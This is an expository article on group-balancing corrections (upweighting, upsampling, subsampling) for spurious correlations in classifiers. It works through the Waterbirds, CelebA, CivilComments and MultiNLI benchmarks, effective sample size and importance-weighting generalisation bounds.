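# Upweighting, upsampling and group-balanced subsampling against spurious correlations

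## Groups, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

Upweighting, upsampling and subsampling are simple corrections for training a classifier on data in which some kinds of example are rare. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as the species of a bird in a photograph. It can learn the wrong pattern when a feature that does not determine the label often occurs with it in those examples. If nearly all the photographs of gulls show the sea, a program can score well by recognising the sea, but it will then misclassify a gull in a wood. Researchers call such a feature a spurious attribute, and its link with the label a spurious correlation. The corrections give the few examples that break the pattern as much influence on training as the many that follow it. Upweighting multiplies the penalty for mistakes on the rare examples, upsampling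 draws them more often, and subsampling discards common examples until the numbers match.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset that has become the standard example. They cut birds out of existing photographs, using the pixel-level outlines supplied with them, and pasted the birds onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The task is to predict this label. The background is the spurious attribute, because the researchers put 95% of the training birds with each label on the matching background and 5% on the other.

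A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, with these training counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, report the same four numbers but swap land and water for both birds and backgrounds. The assignment above is the usual one, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) also give it in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They note that Waterbirds contains some known labelling errors and that most work, including theirs, uses the uncorrected version.

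A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It mislabels all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that mislabels only the 56 waterbirds on land has an average accuracy of 98.8%, but its accuracy on that group is zero.

### Empirical risk minimisation and worst-group accuracy

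The usual way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Write each training example as an input $x$, a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$, so that its group is the pair $g=(y,a)$. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $n_g$ the number in group $g$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how badly the classifier $f$ does on one example. ERM looks for the $f$ with the smallest average loss, and sorting that average by group gives

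$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\;=\;\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(f),$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the average loss within group $g$. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the Waterbirds training set and waterbirds on land 1.2%, so cutting the loss on landbirds on land by 0.01 lowers the objective as much as cutting the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.62.

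There is nothing wrong with this objective if future images arrive in the same proportions as the training images and the average is all that matters. It becomes the wrong objective when the proportions change, or when failure on a small group is costly in itself. *Worst-group accuracy* is the measure for those cases: compute the test accuracy in each group separately and take the lowest,

$$\min_{g}\;\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big).$$

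Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when the mixture contains only the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy a classifier can have when the group proportions change but the examples within each group stay the same. For the background rule it is 0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Trained networks usually do better than the background rule on their worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM until it fitted the whole Waterbirds training set, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

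Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. It holds 2,225 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background rule gets exactly half of the test images right. To report an average accuracy that matches the training distribution, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the background rule back to 95%. They also balanced the validation set, which is used to choose settings such as the learning rate, like the test set. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warn that in an ordinary application the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

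The classifier receives only $x$, not the group label, at both training and test time. But a training procedure that balances groups needs each example's group label, so somebody has to annotate the attribute. For Waterbirds this takes no extra work, since its makers chose the backgrounds, but for most real data it takes a good deal of human labour.

### Three further benchmarks

Much of the later evidence comes from three more datasets, one of images and two of text.

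CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female.

CivilComments contains comments from online forums, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. Its annotations mark mentions of eight identity categories: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion. The coarse version merges these into a single attribute, whether the comment mentions any of them, which combined with the label gives four groups. Some papers keep the categories separate, which changes the groups, so worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

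MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The label is entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, contradiction if it contradicts the first, and neutral if it does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowd workers produced the data, and these words appear far more often in contradictions than in other pairs.

| Dataset and training size | Label | Spurious attribute | Examples | Share |
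|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (162,770) | Not blond | Female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Not blond | Male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond | Female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond | Male | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| CivilComments, coarse (269,038) | Non-toxic | No identity | 148,186 | 55.1% |
| | Non-toxic | Identity | 90,337 | 33.6% |
| | Toxic | No identity | 12,731 | 4.7% |
| | Toxic | Identity | 17,784 | 6.6% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction | No negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
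| | Contradiction | Negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | Entailment | No negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
| | Entailment | Negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | Neutral | No negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | Neutral | Negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

The datasets differ in how well the attribute predicts the label. In Waterbirds, predicting the label from the background alone is 95% accurate, against 76.8% for always answering "landbird". In CelebA, knowing only a person's gender does not improve on always guessing "not blond", which is right 85.1% of the time, because most women and nearly all men in the data are not blond. But 24.2% of the women are blond and only 2.0% of the men, so a classifier that is unsure about the hair in a picture does better on average if it leans towards "not blond" when the face is a man's. CivilComments works the same way, with 16.4% of comments toxic where they mention an identity and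 7.9% where they do not. In MultiNLI, a negation word is a strong but rare signal: 76% of the pairs with one are contradictions, but only 7% of pairs have one.

The labels are balanced in MultiNLI but not in the other three datasets. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, non-blond faces outnumber blond ones by 5.7 to 1, and non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1. A group can therefore be rare partly because its label is rare, which is why Idrissi and colleagues tested corrections that balance the labels and ignore the attribute.

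A *minority group* is one with few training examples, usually one where the spurious pattern fails. Usage varies, however. LaBonte and colleagues apply the term to every group except the largest within each label, so the 66,874 men without blond hair count as a minority group.

Small groups also make worst-group accuracy imprecise. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men. If a classifier gets 85% of them right, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 2.7 percentage points, so a two-point gap between methods on this group is weak evidence that one is better. The smallest test group in CivilComments has 6,455 comments, which puts the standard error at the same accuracy below half a point.

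### Where the corrections come from

Weighting comes from statistics. When a survey reaches too few young people, statisticians correct for this by counting each young respondent as more than one person. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) generalizes this correction to prediction. It weights each observation's contribution to the likelihood when a model learns from inputs with one distribution but has to predict for a population with another. With enough data, the best weight is the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the sample. The same idea applies to groups. If all groups are to count equally, the ratio is inversely proportional to each group's frequency in the training set.

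Shimodaira proved this for misspecified models, which cannot represent the true relation between input and output with any choice of parameters. When a model can represent that relation, unweighted maximum likelihood already converges to it as the data grow. The restriction matters for large neural networks because they are flexible enough to fit almost any training set.

Work on class imbalance, which deals with rare labels such as oil spills in radar images or fraudulent telephone calls, often changes the sample instead of the weights. *Addressing the Curse of Imbalanced Training Sets* (Kubat and Matwin, 1997) is an early source for shrinking the larger class. *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (Japkowicz, 2000) compared randomly repeating examples of the small class until it matched the large one with randomly deleting examples of the large class until it matched the small one. Japkowicz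 trained small neural networks on 125 artificial problems, in which points on a line belonged to alternating intervals of two classes, and varied the number of intervals, the amount of data and the degree of imbalance. Imbalance did no harm when a single threshold separated the classes, but it did more harm as the number of intervals grew. Both methods helped, and deletion did better on the larger training sets. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and one-dimensional toy problems are weak evidence about image networks.

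Class balancing extends to groups by counting pairs of label and attribute instead of labels. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used inverse-frequency balancing of groups as a baseline for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method that keeps shifting weight during training to the group with the highest current loss. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compared loss weighting with deleting majority examples. Idrissi and colleagues then studied whether more elaborate methods improved on plain balancing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) still includes both resampling schemes, with credit to Japkowicz, among nineteen algorithms for text classifiers whose training data come from several sources.

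### Names for the three schemes

The schemes came from different fields, so their names are used inconsistently. The most confusing is "reweighting", which means multiplying the loss in one paper and changing the sampling probability in another.

| | Multiply the loss of rare examples | Draw rare examples more often | Discard common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name used from here on** | **upweighting** | **upsampling** | **subsampling** |
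| Japkowicz | – | over-sampling | down-sizing |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | importance weighting | upweighting | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | reweighting | – | subsampling |
| Idrissi and colleagues | – | reweighting (RWY, RWG) | subsampling (SUBY, SUBG) |
| LaBonte and colleagues | upweighting | upsampling | subsetting |
| Tan and colleagues | – | UpSampling | DownSampling |

In the abbreviations of Idrissi and colleagues, a final Y stands for balancing the labels and a final G for balancing the groups.

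From here on, *upweighting* means drawing training examples uniformly and multiplying each one's loss by a weight inversely proportional to its group's frequency. *Upsampling* leaves the loss unchanged and draws examples so that all groups appear equally often in expectation. Before training, *subsampling* discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. *Class balancing* applies any of these methods using only the class labels, as one might with Waterbirds if the backgrounds were unrecorded.

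The results that Sagawa and colleagues reported as "upweighting" in 2019 are for upsampling, as defined here. Their formula multiplies the loss, but in their experiments they drew from each group with equal probability because an earlier study of class imbalance had found that more effective.

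## How the three schemes change the training distribution

All three schemes aim at the balanced distribution, in which every group has the same probability and the examples within a group keep their old distribution. Write $P$ for the training distribution, $Q$ for the balanced one and $G$ for the number of groups. The expected loss under $Q$ is the plain average of the expected group losses:

$$R_Q(f)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g\big].$$

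ERM averages the same group losses with weights $n_g/n$.

### The three procedures

Upweighting begins with a count of the examples in each group. Every example in group $g$ then gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{n}{G\,n_g}.$$

Training draws examples uniformly, as usual, and multiplies each one's loss by its weight, so that it minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{g_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$.

These weights average 1 over the training set. Other conventions differ by a constant factor. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used $n/n_g$, which is $G$ times as large. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines the schemes for classes, giving the smaller class a weight equal to the ratio of the class sizes and the larger class a weight of 1. Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum of the weighted loss lies. But in plain gradient descent,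 multiplying every weight by a constant acts like changing the learning rate, so two upweighting experiments with different conventions may not be comparable even if they use the same nominal learning rate.

Upsampling does not change the loss. For each place in a training batch, it draws a group uniformly and then draws one example uniformly from that group, with replacement. Each draw therefore picks a given example in group $g$ with probability $1/(G\,n_g)$.

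Subsampling picks $m=\min_g n_g$ examples at random without replacement from each group, where $m$ is the size of the smallest group, and discards the rest. Ordinary ERM then runs on the remaining $Gm$ examples. Idrissi and colleagues use the same subset throughout training.

### Why the expected objective is the same

Sorting the weighted loss by group, as for ERM earlier, gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}w_{g_i}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{G\,n_g}\,L_g(f)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g(f).$$

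The expected loss of a single upsampled draw is

$$\sum_g\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g(f).$$

These are the same function of $f$, so they have the same gradient, the vector of slopes that a training algorithm uses to update the parameters. If each step used the whole training set, both schemes would produce identical models from the same starting point. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) points out that the two schemes' estimates have the same expectation at every parameter value but can have very different variances.

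Under subsampling, an example in group $g$ is kept with probability $m/n_g$ and, if kept, contributes $1/(Gm)$ of its loss. For a fixed classifier $f$, its expected contribution over all possible subsets is therefore $1/(G\,n_g)$ of its loss, as before. But training uses only one subset, and the classifier that minimises the loss on that subset generally differs from the one that minimises the average loss over all subsets. An and colleagues treat upsampling and subsampling together as "resampling" and find that both reproduce the desired loss exactly. This holds because their model gives every member of a group the same loss function, so discarding members loses no information. Real photographs of landbirds differ from one another, so a subset gives a less precise estimate of the same $R_Q$.

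### Waterbirds worked through

With $n=4{,}795$ and $G=4$, the formulas give these values:

| Group | Images | Share of ERM objective | Weight $w_g$ | Chance of surviving subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 1.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 | 30.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 | 5.3% |

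Balancing gives each group a 25% share. An image's weight is also the expected number of times it is drawn under upsampling in 4,795 draws, because $n\cdot 1/(G\,n_g)=w_g$. On average, each waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times in one such pass, and each landbird on land once in $4\times 3{,}498=13{,}992$ draws, or about three passes. Subsampling keeps $4\times 56=224$ images, 4.7% of the training set.

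All three schemes learn about waterbirds on land from the same 56 photographs. They differ only in how they treat the other groups.

Balancing the groups raises the probability of a waterbird from 1.6% to 50% among birds on a land background and lowers it from 85.2% to 50% among those on a water background. Predicting the type of bird from the background is 95% accurate on the training distribution but only 50% accurate on the balanced one, so the background alone no longer helps lower the loss.

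### Class frequencies and predicted probabilities

Balancing groups also changes how common each label is. Waterbirds rise from 23.2% of the training distribution to 50%, blond faces in CelebA from 14.9% to 50%, and toxic comments in CivilComments from 11.3% to 50%. The labels in MultiNLI were already balanced, but pairs with a negation word rise from 7% to 50%.

Reweighting can break the correlation without making the groups equal. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines balancing as weighting each example by $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$, which makes the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ independent but leaves the frequency of each unchanged. For Waterbirds, the weights are 0.78 for landbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 14.7 for waterbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. With these weights, the probability of a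 waterbird is 23.2% on both backgrounds. The drawback is that the groups remain unequal, and waterbirds on water fall from 22% of the objective to 6%.

The change in class frequencies distorts predicted probabilities. A model that fits the balanced distribution outputs $Q(y\mid x)$, which overstates labels that are rare in the original population. Bayes' rule gives a correction that needs no retraining: multiply each output by the ratio of the old class frequency to the new one, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

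$$\tilde P(y\mid x)=\frac{Q(y\mid x)\,P(y)/Q(y)}{\sum_{y'}Q(y'\mid x)\,P(y')/Q(y')}.$$

If a balanced Waterbirds model gives an image an 80% chance of being a waterbird, the corrected figure is 54.7%.

After class balancing, this formula restores the original probabilities exactly, because class balancing leaves the inputs within each class unchanged. After group balancing it restores only the class frequencies, and the result describes a population in which the background is still unrelated to the bird. To recover the original distribution, the correction must use group frequencies. When the attribute $a$ is plain from the image, as a background usually is, this means

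$$P(y\mid x)\propto Q(y\mid x)\,P(y,a).$$

The same 80% output then becomes 6.0% on land and 95.8% on water. These probabilities are correct for new images drawn in the same proportions as the training set, but they bring back the dependence on background that balancing removed. The choice of correction therefore depends on the population the classifier will be used on. Both formulas also assume that the outputs equal $Q(y\mid x)$, which may not hold for a network that has memorised its training set.

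The same conflict appears in average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that upsampling, compared with ERM, lowered average accuracy on the original proportions from 97.0% to 95.1% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA, while raising worst-group accuracy by 24 and 36 points respectively. A classifier that ignores the background misclassifies some images where the bird is hard to see and the background would have indicated the right answer.

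### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing works as intended in a simple case. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, after replacing the top of each image with red or blue noise whose colour correlated with the label. On test images where colour and label were unrelated, a network trained on the unbalanced data was 71.7% accurate overall and 38.0% on its worst group. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%. Colour could be predicted almost perfectly from the internal features of the network trained on unbalanced data, but only at chance level from those of the network trained on balanced data.

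The researchers then added a green cross at the top left or top right as a second spurious attribute, and balanced only the label and the noise colour. Accuracy was 64.7% overall and 55.5% on the worst group. This is expected, because balancing does not change the examples within each group. If waterbirds were photographed in flight more often than landbirds on both backgrounds, the balanced Waterbirds data would keep that pattern. Accidental features of the 56 waterbirds on land would gain influence, because those images now make up a quarter of the objective.

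Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives an example in which a model's weight on one spurious feature rises from 2/3 to 1 when the other is removed. The example deletes the feature rather than balancing it, but a model could also shift to the remaining feature after balancing.

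Annotating more attributes helps only up to a point, because each two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes and two labels make 2,048 groups, or an average of 2.3 Waterbirds images per group. Many groups would be empty, and no weight can balance a group with no examples. Balancing each attribute separately avoids this, but combinations of attributes may still predict the label.

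Correct group labels also don't help when the visible feature mixes label and attribute. In another experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, the noise had one colour only if both the label and the attribute were 0, and the other colour in the remaining three groups. Even with four equal groups, a rule based on colour alone is right 75% of the time. The trained network's accuracy was 67.2% on test images without this entanglement, and 0% on its worst group.

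Groups can also differ in difficulty. Equal weights minimise the average of the group losses, which can still leave the largest one high. Losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.3, which is lower than a loss of 0.35 in every group. Some groups may contain more label noise, and small groups usually generalise worse. Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy in the smallest group of Waterbirds, compared with 1.0 in the largest, for a strongly regularised group DRO model. Hill and colleagues note that equal group proportions may not give the highest worst-group accuracy, though they often come close.

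Other weights might do better, but finding them is hard. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and some technical conditions hold, the model with the best worst-group loss minimises the weighted loss for some weighting. Finding that weighting amounts to solving the worst-group problem itself. Without convexity, such a weighting may not exist. In their example with two data points, every weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although another model achieves 0.6.

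On MultiNLI, upsampling reached 64.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upsampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that, because the negation signal appears in only a small share of the pairs, balancing removes a mild correlation but also discards most of the information in the common groups. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

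### Can balancing remove every spurious correlation?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing cannot solve the problem of spurious correlations in language data. It uses "balancing" broadly, to mean adding or filtering examples until features stop predicting the label. The argument builds on *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label on its own, since context can reverse the meaning of any word.

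Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to combinations of words. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean showing each one equally often with both labels, which would leave the model nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document removes all the signal.

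The argument is valid, but it depends on a very wide definition of "spurious". If a text determines its label, some combination of its words must predict that label, so a definition that counts every such combination as spurious would rule out the task itself. Group balancing targets only one named attribute, which it makes uninformative on its own, and it leaves the bird's shape as informative as before. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations, and they leave open whether a useful middle ground exists.

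They also doubt that such a middle ground would be desirable, because readers need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. Losing these assumptions is the same drawback described above as lost average accuracy. They make an exception for social biases, which would include gender in CelebA and identity in CivilComments.

The concurrent paper *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) offers a way to separate harmful correlations from useful ones. In its artificial language, reviews of pizza tend to be positive and reviews of sushi negative. The combinations pizza-positive and sushi-negative each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. Changing the dish in a sentence does not change its sentiment, so this correlation is spurious in the causal sense. Group balancing by dish and sentiment sets $\alpha$ to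 zero, while "delicious" continues to predict a positive review. In this toy example, balancing therefore removes the harmful correlation and keeps the useful one. But choosing what to balance requires knowing which features the label does not depend on, and Eisenstein argues that statistics alone cannot supply this knowledge.

Negation is a harder case, because adding "not" to a sentence can change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Balancing MultiNLI lowers the probability of a contradiction, given a negation word, from 76% to 33%. The word alone then no longer predicts the label, but a model still has to read it together with the rest of the sentence.

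## The statistical cost of unequal weights

Balancing Waterbirds gives a quarter of the objective to the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so the trained classifier depends heavily on which 56 were collected. The resulting variance comes from the finite dataset. It is the same for upweighting and upsampling, and a better optimiser cannot remove it. Individual gradient steps add further noise.

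### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians express this loss of precision as an *effective sample size*. Suppose $n$ independent measurements $z_i$ all have variance $\sigma^2$, and take their weighted mean. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

A plain mean of $N$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The two are equal when $N$ is

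$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965), according to R Documentation's *EffectiveSampleSize*. Kish proposed it on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999) and concluded that it is conservative, meaning the true loss of precision may be smaller than the formula implies. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, and any inequality lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$.

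For the inverse-frequency weights $w_g=n/(G\,n_g)$, the weights sum to $n$, and their squares sum to

$$\sum_g n_g\left(\frac{n}{G\,n_g}\right)^2=\frac{n^2}{G^2}\sum_g\frac{1}{n_g}.$$

Dividing gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}=G\cdot H,\qquad H=\frac{G}{\sum_g 1/n_g},$$

where $H$ is the harmonic mean of the group sizes. Small values dominate a harmonic mean. The four Waterbirds groups have an ordinary mean size of 1,199 but a harmonic mean of 163, so the 4,795 training images are worth about 652 equally weighted ones. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

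| Dataset | Training examples | Effective sample size with weights | Examples left by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 652 | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 20,200 | 5,548 |
| CivilComments, coarse | 269,038 | 104,900 | 50,924 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 27,800 | 9,126 |

The figures in the third column also hold for upsampling, because repeated copies of an image carry no new information.

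On this count alone, weighting should always beat subsampling. Let $\sigma_g^2$ be the variance of a fixed classifier's loss within group $g$, and $m$ the size of the smallest group. The estimated balanced loss has variance

$$\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}\ \text{ with weights},\qquad \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m}\ \text{ with subsampling}.$$

No group is smaller than $m$, so no term is larger with weighting than with subsampling, even if some groups vary more than others. *Effective sample size aggregation*, a note on weighting in causal studies, gives the general rule that among weights that balance the data equally well, those with the larger effective sample size are preferable. If subsampling produces a better classifier than weighting, the reason must be something this calculation omits.

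However, this advantage is at most a factor of $G$. The sum of the $1/n_g$ is at least $1/m$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at most $G^2m$, while subsampling keeps $Gm$ examples. With four groups, the effective sample size under weighting is therefore at most four times as large as under subsampling, which would halve the standard error. In Waterbirds, it is 2.9 times as large.

### Little help for the smallest group

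Effective sample size describes the precision of an average over groups, but worst-group accuracy depends on one group. All 56 waterbirds on land have the same weight, so any average over that group uses 56 images. If a fixed classifier has a true error rate of 25% in every group, its measured error on those images has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points under all three schemes. For landbirds on land, the standard error is 0.7 points with weights and 5.8 with subsampling. For the balanced average, it is 1.7 points with weights and 2.9 with subsampling.

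Collecting more of the common images barely raises the effective sample size. In Waterbirds, having ten times as many images of landbirds on land would raise it from 652 to 659, while adding 56 images of waterbirds on land would raise it to 1,026.

The calculation takes the classifier as given, so it ignores how the training images affect what the network learns. A network that learns the shape of a landbird from photographs taken on land may also recognise waterbirds on land better, so the extra images that weighting keeps could indirectly help the smallest group. The size of the minority group still sets a lower bound on the worst-case error, which limits how much those images can help.

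### A generalisation bound for weighted training

In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) derived a learning guarantee that quantifies this loss of precision. As in Shimodaira's work, each example's weight $w$ is the ratio of its probability under the target distribution, here the balanced distribution $Q$, to its probability under the training distribution $P$. Their bound depends on the largest weight, $M$, and the mean squared weight over the training distribution, $d_2=\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. The logarithm of $d_2$ is a Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart $Q$ and $P$ are.

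For a fixed classifier, a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w(f)$ is the weighted training loss. Both properties have simple values for group weights, if the group shares in the sample match those in the population. The mean squared weight is $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, and the largest weight is $n/(Gm)$. Substituting them gives

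$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{3\,Gm}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

The bound depends only on the size of the balanced subset and the effective sample size, not on the nominal size of the dataset. For Waterbirds these are 224 and 652, so at 95% confidence the balanced error exceeds the weighted training error by at most 10.5 percentage points. The same formula gives 17.2 points for 224 equally weighted images and 3.6 for 4,795.

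These figures are for a classifier chosen before seeing the data. If training picks one from a finite set, $\log(1/\delta)$ grows by the logarithm of the number of candidates. A million candidates raise the Waterbirds margin from 10.5 to 27.7 points. The bound explains the statistical effect of unequal weights in a small model. For a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, the margin is far above 100 points, so the bound is still true but cannot predict accuracy.

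The mean squared weight matters more than the largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) illustrates this with two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 0.05 apart. Their ratio grows without limit in the tails, so the largest weight, $M$, is infinite. But the huge weights occur only where both curves are close to zero, and the mean squared weight, $d_2$, stays finite. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite $d_2$, although its margin shrinks more slowly with the sample size $n$, as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

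Their toy experiment shows what happens when $d_2$ is infinite. They trained linear classifiers on points from a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters and tested them on a different mixture, using exact weights to correct for the difference. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, because a few extreme points carried almost all the weight. Group weights stay finite as long as every group contains at least one example.

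Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under mild conditions, the weighted loss of some classifier in the set differs from its true value by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4n)}$, with a small but fixed probability. This result applies less well to group balancing because it assumes that the set includes a classifier that is always wrong. That classifier's weighted loss varies only because the total weight varies between samples. Weights computed from the actual group counts always sum to $n$, which removes that source of error.

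### Why full correction need not be optimal

Inverse-frequency weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the balanced loss. But a slightly biased estimate with much lower variance can have a smaller average error.

Take 950 measurements from one group and 50 from another, each with variance 1, where the group means differ by 0.2. The aim is to estimate the balanced mean, halfway between the two. Give the minority's sample mean a weight $\lambda$ and the majority's $1-\lambda$. The expected squared error is

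$$\underbrace{0.2^2\left(\lambda-\tfrac12\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2}{50}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{950}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda\approx0.34$.

| Minority weight | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 0.0081 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 | 1,000 |
| 0.34 (best) | 0.0010 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 353 |
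| 0.50 (full correction) | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 190 |

Full correction is much better than none, and the best partial weight lowers the error by a further 28%. With ten times the data in each group, the best weight rises to 0.48 and improves on full correction by only 4%. Partial weights therefore help mainly with small samples, because variance shrinks as data accumulate but bias does not.

The best weight also depends on the gap between the group means. If the means were equal, the best weight would be 0.05, which amounts to no correction. If the means differed by 1, it would be 0.49. In practice the gap has to be estimated, and with these 1,000 measurements the estimate has a standard error of 0.145, not much less than the gap itself. The formula is therefore hardest to apply when the minority is small, which is when it matters most.

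Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, derive the same trade-off for linear regression. Their two groups share the same slopes on $d$ features but have different intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. The model has a single intercept and cannot see the group, so it has to compromise. With $s$ for the minority's share of the training data, $t$ for its share of the target and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the best minority weight is approximately

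$$\lambda^*=\frac{t+\eta s}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n\,s(1-s)}\left(\frac{\sigma}{a_1-a_0}\right)^2.$$

With no features, this reproduces the 0.34 and 0.48 above. Each extra feature adds a coefficient to estimate and increases the variance, which moves the best weight towards the training proportions. With nine features and the original 1,000 measurements, the best weight is about 0.12, although the approximation assumes a large sample.

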